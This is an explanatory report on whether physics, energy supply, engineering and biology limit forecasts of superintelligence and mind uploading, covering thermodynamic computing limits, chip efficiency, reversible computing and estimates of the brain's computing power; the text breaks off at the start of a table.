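# Physical, energy and biological limits on forecasts of mind uploading and superintelligence

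## What do the forecasts claim, and what kinds of limit could prove them wrong?

Forecasts of advanced machine intelligence predict that computers will match the human mind, surpass it, or run copies of it. They all assume that the world can supply enough computation, energy and materials, and that engineers can copy or improve on what biology does. Physicists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have challenged these assumptions on grounds that include the heat that computing gives off, the electricity that chips draw, the labour of mapping a brain and the compromises in evolved brains. Whether a challenge succeeds depends on what the forecast claims and on the kind of limit involved.

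### What the forecasters claim

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as a system that far exceeds the best human performance in practically every intellectual field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what the system is made of, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or even brain tissue grown in a dish. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but the definition excludes them because they are not single intellects and perform much worse than one person in many fields.

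Some forecasters claim that superintelligence could follow quickly once AI systems do AI research themselves, because each improvement in AI would speed up the next. This rapid, accelerating progress is called an intelligence explosion. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a policy paper whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, holds that it could compress years of progress into months or less. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced models, and running many copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions more. Each copy would need chips and electricity, so the supply of both could limit how far and how fast this process goes.

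Most such forecasts concern de novo AI, which people design and train without copying a brain, as they do today's language models. Its forecasters claim that it will surpass human ability before anyone copies a human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a forum post written with help from an AI model, takes this view and describes it as nearly universal among people who have considered the matter.

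Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning the brain's structure in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. The idea appeals because nobody would have to understand intelligence first. The builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Forecasters of emulation claim that extensions of current technology will make it possible. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, suggests the late 2040s for a first human brain model but allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

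An emulation has to match the brain's internal workings, while a simulation only has to match its outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

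Mind uploading means emulating a particular person's brain, and its forecasters claim that people could one day keep back-up copies of themselves. This is stronger than the general claim about brain emulation. Schons, for example, expects the first human models to combine data from many brains and carry nobody's memories or personality.

### Units and magnitudes

Computer scientists measure a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), such as multiplications, that it performs on decimal numbers each second. Nvidia's H100 AI chip reaches 67 trillion (6.7 × 10¹³) FLOP/s on the general-purpose circuits that a brain simulation would use.

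Estimates in this field often differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and these differences change the forecast dates. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, as Bostrom assumed in one of his scenarios, it grows tenfold in about five years. He gave two figures for the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the thousandfold difference moved his date for brain-equivalent hardware by about fifteen years.

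Power is energy used per second. One watt is one joule per second, and the kilowatt-hour on an electricity bill is 3.6 million joules. The human brain runs on about 20 W, or roughly half a kilowatt-hour a day, according to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. An H100 draws 700 W at peak load, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical analysis of AI forecasts. These loads compare with the electricity system as follows, in multiples of the brain's 20 W.

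| | Power | Human brains that would run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 W | 1 |
| One H100 chip at peak load | 700 W | 35 |
| Large power station | 1 GW (a billion watts) | 50 million |
| All generating capacity in the United States | about 1,200 GW | 60 billion |

The eight billion human brains now alive together run on about 160 GW, less than a seventh of American generating capacity.

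### Four kinds of limit

Engineering cannot overcome a limit set by the laws of physics. Bostrom used one such limit, the speed of light, to show that computing power cannot keep doubling forever. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. Since nothing travels faster than light, the volume that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth. A forecast that needs endless doubling is therefore false, barring new physics. This argument does not constrain forecasts for the next few decades, and Bostrom thought that the trend in chip performance would stop being a reliable guide long before computers came near any absolute bound.

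Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, points out that the speed of light also limits how quickly a system can respond when its main computing parts are far apart. A signal following the Earth's surface takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side, not far below the roughly 100 milliseconds he gives for the human brain's response time. A physical limit of this sort rules out only a particular combination of properties, in this case being planet-wide and responding instantly. It also applies only to machines that the underlying law covers. For example, the Landauer limit, which is the least heat a computer must release when it erases a bit of information, does not apply to operations that erase nothing.

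Engineering limits apply to a particular technology. Under Amdahl's law, when many processors share a job, the part that has to run step by step limits how much faster the job can run. If that part is one ten-thousandth of the work, the job can't run more than 10,000 times faster, however many processors are added. *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* concludes from such reasoning that processor-based simulators "using the present computing paradigms and technology" cannot simulate the whole brain, least of all in real time. Experience so far fits the claim about speed. Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University that had 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain, with guessed wiring. It used 14,000 graphics chips and ran 120 times slower than real time, mainly because the chips spent their time waiting for messages from one another.

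But that conclusion depends largely on the word "present." An engineering limit shows that something is impossible with a certain technology, and technologies change. In 1998 Bostrom expected the silicon technology of his day to reach its physical limit in about 2007, and he listed several ways past it that were already in development. The fastest supercomputer he could cite performed 1.5 trillion operations per second, and one H100 chip now performs about forty times as many.

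A third obstacle is the rate at which supplies can grow. The forum post on emulation estimates that scanning one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff. This assumes that fast existing optics will work with a newer way of preparing tissue. The microscopes would be fairly simple to build, but too few exist, and the makers of their components would have to expand first. Finishing in three months would take about four times as many microscopes. A shortage like this would delay what a forecast predicts, but would prove the forecast wrong only if it gave a date. More money would not shorten some delays. The chemical preparation of the tissue, for example, takes several weeks however many machines are available, so Schons doubts that AI will speed up brain emulation as much as it speeds up purely digital work.

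Finally, some limits apply to evolved organisms. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, lists the main ones: an organism consists of cells with a particular metabolism, it has to build itself from the inside, and it has to cope with a particular environment. If neurons fired more than about three times per second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, so only about 1% of them can be active at once. Cooling is also limited, because the blood that carries heat away arrives at body temperature. A data centre with a grid connection and chilled water has neither problem. Such limits show that something was hard for evolution, but they apply to machines only where machines share the cause, such as the time a signal needs to cross a larger brain.

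### What the brain proves

The human brain shows that human intelligence is physically possible on 20 W. Sandberg calls the brain's energy use "merely a proof of existence", and little else follows from it. A commenter in the forum thread *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* estimates that training a brilliant human mind takes at most 3 megawatt-hours, which is what a 20 W brain uses in 17 years. The comment prices this at $30 or less, but at ten cents a kilowatt-hour it comes to $300, which is still trivial. The estimate leaves out any energy evolution used to produce the structure that, as Bostrom notes, a brain has at birth. Even so, the minimum energy that the laws of nature require for human-level thought can't be more than the brain itself uses.

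A machine could need less than the brain's 20 W. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer some microseconds. The brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. A processor that draws 100 W for ten microseconds uses a thousandth of a joule, nearly eight orders of magnitude less. Sorting is a narrow task, and nobody knows how much of human thought a machine could do with similar energy savings.

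A machine could also need more than 20 W. The largest supercomputers draw over a million times as much power as a brain, and *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies* judges that they still do not approximate human intelligence. A new design might be less energy-efficient than the brain by any factor. Emulation is tied more closely to the brain's own numbers than de novo AI is, because an emulation has to reproduce neural events, while a designed system only has to do the task.

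A limit refutes a forecast only if the forecast requires more than the limit allows, and showing this takes at least rough estimates of both quantities. Suppose that a human-level machine needs a thousand times the brain's power, or 20 kW. A million such machines would draw 20 GW, under 2% of American generating capacity. If each machine instead needs a million times the brain's power, one would draw 20 MW, a fiftieth of the output of a 1 GW power station, and a million would draw 20 TW, about as much as humanity now uses. Today's energy supply could then power one such machine but not a million. Much of the dispute over energy depends on which multiplier a writer picks and how many minds the forecast assumes.

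A forecast that breaks no limit may still fail. Writing about emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom note that if the brain's activity is a physically computable function, a computer can in principle compute it, but that this does not show the computation is feasible in practice. Bostrom had earlier observed that studies of physical feasibility can show at best what will happen if people want it, and never when it will happen.

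### Optimists and constraint-focused writers

Optimists hold that the limits are distant or that engineers can get round them. They note that computing kept growing as it moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. They also expect that a machine can skip much of what neurons do. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that a full emulation would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second, but that 10¹⁶ would be enough to match the function of every brain region. Sandberg argues that assuming a dangerous technology will not work is a poor safeguard, and that energy estimates are too loose a constraint to be reassuring. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen eventually, though probably not for a few decades.

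Writers who focus on constraints reply that forecasters extrapolate trends and ignore the resources those trends require. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers objects in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that the debate neglects the physical reality of computation. He complains that people treat scaling and hardware improvement as abstract ideas, fit for philosophical thought experiments (passage reproduced in the blog post *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025). Stiefel and Coggan argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) that a superintelligence built on present semiconductors would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than highly industrialised nations have.

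A calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* shows why falling prices do not reassure this camp. Renting an A100, the H100's predecessor, costs about $1 an hour, including roughly ten cents for electricity. If better manufacturing made everything except the electricity a hundred times cheaper, the hour would still cost about eleven cents, only a ninefold fall. Electricity would then be the binding constraint, the limit that is reached first and so sets the pace.

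Many writers hold some of both views. Takahashi finds nothing in physics that rules out an affordable device that computes as much as a brain, but expects that going far beyond human performance on conventional digital computers would take a great deal of energy. The 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion argues that automated research could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on the American outlet Axios, the paper also concedes that limits on computing hardware could slow or prevent the explosion.

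## How much computation does physics allow per joule?

How far computing hardware can improve depends partly on how many operations it can perform per joule of energy. An H100 chip performs about 1.4 trillion (1.4 × 10¹²) operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Thermodynamics limits the number of operations per joule for any computer that erases information. Chips of the present kind have a much lower limit, which depends on how engineers build them.

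### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A computer stores a bit in a physical object with two possible states, such as a capacitor that either holds a charge or doesn't. To erase the bit, the computer sets it to a standard state, say 0, whatever state it was in before. Its earlier state then can't be recovered from the bit alone. But the laws that govern individual particles are reversible, so anyone who knew the exact state of every particle now could work out their earlier states. The erased information therefore can't vanish, and instead passes into the random motion of the surrounding atoms as heat.

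Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, express this through entropy, the amount of information that a full description of those atoms would take. Each erased bit raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2, about 0.693, comes from the bit's two possible states. Multiplying by the absolute temperature T turns entropy into heat:

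heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit of information releases at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. John von Neumann suggested in 1949 that every logical operation must release about kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that only operations that lose information have to release heat, which left open the possibility of computing without losing information.

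Antoine Bérut and colleagues first tested the limit directly in 2012, using a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead in one of two positions, which served as 0 and 1. They drove the bead to the same position wherever it had started, and calculated from its movements how much heat this released. As they slowed the process down, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

Electronic memory has since come close to the limit as well. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy. It works at -269°C, where the minimum is about seventy times lower than at room temperature because it is proportional to temperature. But cooling doesn't lower the total energy required, because even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy moving heat from the cold bit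 to its warmer surroundings to bring the total back to kT ln 2 at room temperature.

### From erased bits to arithmetic

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, uses the limit to estimate the most computation possible per joule. One joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases eight bits, which the note rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate results. The maximum is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips reach about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

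Most of this gap comes from the energy of each logical step. According to Reilly and Lloyd, a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation releases about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some 35,000 times the Landauer limit, which accounts for 4.5 orders of magnitude. The other two arise because Forethought's calculation assumes ten erasures per arithmetic operation, while at 10¹³ FLOP per joule each arithmetic operation uses as much energy as a thousand of these transistor operations.

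The estimate of ten erasures per operation is the weakest step. It counts little more than the information lost between an operation's inputs and its output, but a real circuit multiplies numbers through many small gates that each discard information. Takahashi estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses about N bits in an ideal circuit of reversible gates but N log N in a more realistic one, which is 24 bits for 8-bit numbers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a highly optimised ordinary chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for one 4-bit operation. If the number of switches grows with the square of the number length, as they assume for energy, an 8-bit operation would need 120 to 12,000. Even if each switch dissipated only kT ln 2, the ceiling would fall by one to three orders of magnitude.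 A machine could therefore reach Forethought's figure, which is presented as a limit for non-reversible computing, only if the steps inside each operation were almost entirely reversible.

### The nearer limit of present chips

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, which represents ones and zeros by electric charge and turns most of the energy of that charge into heat at every switch. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding up two costs, the energy of switching transistors and the energy of charging the wires between them. They also considered the current that leaks through transistors, but found it negligible in modern designs. A wire's cost is its capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. Their estimate rests on these ranges:

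| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Transistor switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal multiplier, without and with control circuits |
| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | At least one wire per switch |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
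| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | Today's value, or at best a tenth of it |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V today |

Transistors need a reliability margin because the random motion of their atoms would often flip a bit stored with only kT ln 2 of energy. Wires also matter because their capacitance per centimetre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022, while transistors improved.

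Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from these ranges and obtained a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Operations on 16-bit numbers should take sixteen times as much energy, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. They interpret this as a 50% chance that progress in CMOS will end before a further 207-fold improvement. In a summary, they put the remaining room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

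The estimate is generous because it treats the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical of the whole chip, which leaves out most of the energy used to fetch data. By the paper's figures, reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, over thirty times as much as a 16-bit arithmetic operation. Chips fetch less often by using each number several times. However, the estimate excludes analogue and optical computing, chips that compute inside their memory, carbon nanotube wiring and reversible logic. Forecasters looking past the 2040s could assume one of these instead.

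The available comparison of the industry's progress since 2023 comes from a personal website, Caballo Compute's *The Physics of Intelligence*. It puts the energy of one multiplication with addition at 710 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) on the H100 and 220 on its successor, the B200, and projects about 120 for the newer GB300. These figures imply a sixfold gain, which would leave about 35-fold of the possible 200-fold. But the site does not give the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. Under the square rule that Ho and colleagues use, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would by itself cut the energy fourfold, more than the difference between the H100 and the B200, so the gain at equal bit length could be small.

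Transistors are improving more slowly than the historical trend for whole chips. In June 2026, IBM announced a manufacturing process that could reach the market within five years. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the company's 2021 process. A doubling every 2.7 years would have produced a 3.6-fold gain between 2021 and 2026. To match that trend, chip designers would have to find the rest of the gain elsewhere, for instance by using shorter numbers and moving less data. This fits the judgement in Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) that conventional logic is fast approaching practical limits.

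### Light speed, heat removal and the ultimate bounds

The speed of light limits how large a machine can be if its parts have to work in step. The H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, and light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle. Parts farther apart than that can't exchange a signal in every cycle, and signals in real wires are slower than light. Designers can let distant parts work independently for a while, but this helps little when each step needs the result of the previous one.

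Heat pushes designers the other way, towards larger and sparser machines. If all of the H100's 700 W left through its 8.1 square centimetres of silicon, each square centimetre would have to shed about 86 W, roughly ten times as much as an electric hotplate. Stacking ten such layers would produce ten times the heat beneath the same top surface. At any scale, doubling every dimension of a solid block of circuitry multiplies its heat by eight but its surface by only four. Heat removal therefore limits how much computing fits into a given space, but not how much computation is possible per joule. A builder with enough room can spread the machine out and accept longer delays, and reducing the energy per operation allows denser packing.

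Quantum mechanics sets much higher bounds, which also hold for reversible machines. Hans Bremermann used the energy contained in matter, mc², and Planck's constant, h, to conclude that a kilogram can process at most mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, bits per second. Seth Lloyd used the Margolus-Levitin theorem, which limits a system with energy E to 4E/h operations per second. Özkural (2015) recounts in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* that Lloyd assumed all the mass of a one-kilogram computer could turn into energy and arrived at about 10⁵¹ operations per second on 10³¹ bits. The energy in these formulas is the energy the machine contains, which need not turn into waste heat.

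Neither bound constrains current forecasts. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, 36 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. Even if speed grew tenfold every five years, a machine of about a kilogram would take roughly 180 years to reach that figure.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for a computer that never erases information. An ordinary adder loses information, because an output of 8 doesn't show whether it added 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. A reversible adder keeps enough extra information to recover its inputs. This information would soon fill the memory, and erasing it would release the heat that reversibility was meant to avoid. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. As Works in Progress explains, his method runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs it backwards, so that everything except the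 copy returns to its starting state.

Reversible logic can save energy long before chips approach the Landauer limit. A conventional circuit throws away the charge in a transistor when the bit changes, while an "adiabatic" circuit shifts its voltages gradually and returns much of the charge to the power supply. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for such circuits, points out that the charge has a path back only if the circuit also un-computes the bit. A real circuit that loses information therefore dissipates its full switching energy of 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which is tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2.

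Adiabatic circuits trade speed for energy roughly one for one, according to *RENESIS*, so a chip running at half speed uses about half the energy per operation. Doing the same work in the same time then takes two chips. If the rule held, a thousandfold saving would take a thousand chips, which would be worthwhile only if chips became very cheap relative to electricity. Each chip may also have to be bigger. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) proposes a way to convert existing designs but predicts that this would increase their area.

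Running a calculation backwards also takes memory and extra steps. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, model a long calculation as a chain of steps in which the computer can hold only a few saved states. To clear a saved state without erasing information, the computer needs the state before it, which it may have to compute again. With room for eight saved states, a calculation that erases nothing can run for at most 128 steps. Each additional saved state doubles the maximum length but nearly triples the number of operations.

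They conclude that the method using the least energy is usually a mix of the two approaches. If a computer has room for four saved states, and erasing one takes eight times as much energy as a reversible operation, then erasing after every step uses nine units of energy per step, one for the operation and eight for the erasure. The best schedule advances four steps with nine reversible operations and then erases once, which uses 17 units, or 4.25 per step. If erasure takes no more energy than a reversible operation, erasing after every step is best. Real hardware has to finish in a limited time, so its reversible operations also give off some heat, and a fully reversible computation can waste energy.

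Error correction also sets a minimum energy use. Noise flips bits at random, and a machine that corrects them must erase the information about which bits flipped. Reilly and Lloyd show that the amount erased grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, however rare the errors are. For an error rate ε, it is about ε log(1/ε) bits per operation. If one operation in a million fails, this comes to 0.00002 bits, so the minimum heat per operation is one fifty-thousandth of the minimum for erasing one bit. Practical error correction would need more energy, but this limit is still far below anything ordinary logic could reach.

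Prototypes have shown that reversible computing can save energy, though the savings so far are modest. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing, used about 30% less energy in August 2025 than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, calls it the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recycles energy. Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, because it is slow and packing chips more closely to compensate raises the cost.

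Vaire itself claims larger savings. Kahn (2025) reported in May 2025 that the company expected to halve the electricity for many computations, though nobody outside it had yet verified this. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder. If this is the ratio of conventional to actual energy use, the saving is 29%, in line with Science News. The test was also an easy one, since Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the first chip's logic simple and unoptimised. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical savings of up to 4,000-fold and a plan for a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. But in September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still described a promising component that further demonstrators had to follow.

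Superconducting circuits have come much nearer to the Landauer limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that released 24 kT per junction (its basic switching element), about 35 times the limit at the adder's own temperature. Such circuits need deep cooling, so their total energy use also includes the refrigerator's.

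### The thermodynamics of intelligence

Operations per joule measure how much arithmetic a machine does, but not how much it learns or achieves. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures that come closer to capturing learning and achievement. The first is the number of bits of new structure a system learns about its environment per joule. The second is the number of bits of control it has per joule, which reflects how many distinguishable outcomes its actions can reliably bring about. The paper derives a ceiling on learning of 1/(kT ln 2), about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 K.

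This ceiling holds only for a system that reuses its memory and uses energy to reset it. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a system supplied with all the blank memory it needs could copy any amount of information into it while producing arbitrarily little heat, provided it worked slowly enough. That result does not count the energy needed to prepare the blank memory. An energy figure for an AI system can therefore look arbitrarily good if it leaves out such energy use.

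Takahashi and Hayashi give the example of two small language models, one with 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and one with a billion. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, and it could compress a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of test text by a further 450 million bits. That is about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. But the result depends on the test. With ten times as much text, for example, the figure would have been ten times higher. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore present their measures as a way to compare systems under fixed conditions, not as a universal score for intelligence.

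Özkural tried to bound what a learner can achieve if it starts with no knowledge and searches through possible programs for one that explains its data. The computation this search needs doubles with every bit of the program's length. By one of Lloyd's estimates, the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations, which would guarantee success only for programs of up to about 398 bits, or roughly fifty characters of text. Özkural takes this as evidence that it is important to learn step by step, so that each discovery shortens the search for the next. His bound applies to blind search, and a learner that builds on earlier results can do far better with the same energy.

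None of this work gives a minimum energy for human-level or superhuman intelligence. Calculating one would require knowing how many bits such a system must learn and how many it must erase in the process. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns from larger training runs to the way learning algorithms converge and to engineering losses, such as idle hardware, data movement and cooling. They do not claim that AI is running into thermodynamic limits.

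## How much computation does a human brain perform, and how efficient is it?

A brain doesn't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so nobody can measure its FLOP/s directly. Researchers instead estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform the same tasks. Carlsmith (2020) investigated this for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than 30 experts. He considered four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a part that computers can already imitate, deriving an upper bound from the brain's energy use, and measuring its internal communication.

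Carlsmith sought an amount of computation that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he compares this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough for a bridge of that kind, but a better design might need far fewer.

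### Modelling the brain's mechanisms

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's first method adds up the FLOP/s needed to model this signalling, the changes through which the brain learns, and any other signals between cells. It assumes that a process inside a cell affects performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out processes that don't.

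A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model needs about one FLOP to calculate the effect of one arriving spike, and he allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The model must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper figure is enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electric currents through a neuron's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to regard that much detail as unnecessary.

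Learning is a large source of uncertainty, although many of the changes involved are slower than spikes and might need less computation. Brains also use other signals, such as local electric fields and chemicals that act outside synapses. These are slower, less precisely aimed, less common or less clearly relevant to performance than spikes, and Carlsmith's best guess is that they add little to the total.

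The estimate could be far too low if single neurons do complicated calculations. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to reproduce a neuron's behaviour, and modelling a whole brain with networks that large might take 10²¹ FLOP/s. However, a smaller network might also work. The estimate could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a model might not need to represent each one. The same method could overstate an ordinary computer's capacity by counting the operations needed to model every component. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

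### Scaling up from vision

The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, does the first processing of an image and sends the result to the brain along about a million axons. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina with 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that the retina detects edges and motion. It also does much more, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Estimates based on neural networks that predict its output more accurately are 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

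To scale from the retina to the whole brain, Carlsmith multiplies by 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether he compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina estimate this way gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain, and scaling up the neural network estimates gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Five of the eight orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest results come from disagreement about the retina itself, which is among the better understood parts of the nervous system. The retina is also more specialised than the rest of the brain and changes less with experience.

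Estimates based on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, are lower. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, so it would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match the rate at which people recognise images, about ten per second. The visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the network did everything the visual cortex does, scaling up by neuron count would give only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain.

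The neural networks Carlsmith examined do much less than the visual cortex, which also contributes to movement, prediction and learning. They also make classification errors that people don't. Correcting for either shortfall raises the estimate by an amount that nobody can measure. Carlsmith therefore treats the comparison as only weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

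### Estimates from energy

An estimate based on energy divides the brain's power by the energy of one basic operation. An early example is *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. He took 10 W as the useful part of the brain's consumption. His basic operation was a nerve impulse's jump between neighbouring gaps in an axon's insulation, which are about a millimetre apart.

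The axon's membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and each passing impulse discharges it. Merkle put the capacitance C of one gap and the insulated stretch beside it at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and the voltage V at 0.11 volts. The energy lost per jump is then:

½CV² = ½ × (9 × 10⁻¹³) × (0.11)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

A 10 W brain can power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ such jumps per second. People recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, from which Merkle estimated that a signal passes roughly one synapse per millimetre, so the number of jumps also approximates the number of synaptic operations. After comparing this figure with estimates from synapse counts and from the retina, he concluded that the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

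Merkle used the energy that a nerve impulse takes in a real brain. Carlsmith's upper bound instead uses the Landauer limit, which is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit at body temperature (310 K):

20 W ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10²² because he puts the limit at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half its correct value at that temperature.

A limit on erasures limits FLOP/s only if the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to do the same work. A brain that computed reversibly could erase fewer. There are also doubts about how the physics applies to the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, points out that Landauer's original formula covers a simple case. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain is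 unlikely to take more FLOP/s than the bound allows.

### Communication, and Carlsmith's conclusion

Another way to compare brains and computers is by how much information moves around inside them. Carlsmith discusses these communication estimates only briefly and did not check them himself. The research group AI Impacts measured communication in traversed edges per second, the number of times per second that a message passes along a connection in a network. According to Sandberg, the group estimated about 10¹⁴ for the human brain, a level he expected some computers to reach soon. This is in the middle of Carlsmith's range for spikes arriving at synapses, which makes sense because both figures count messages passing between neurons.

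Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. The table converts his figures into numbers of H100 chips, based on the chip's speed for operations on 16-bit numbers.

| FLOP/s | Place in Carlsmith's estimates | H100 chips | Power of the chips |
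|---|---|---|---|
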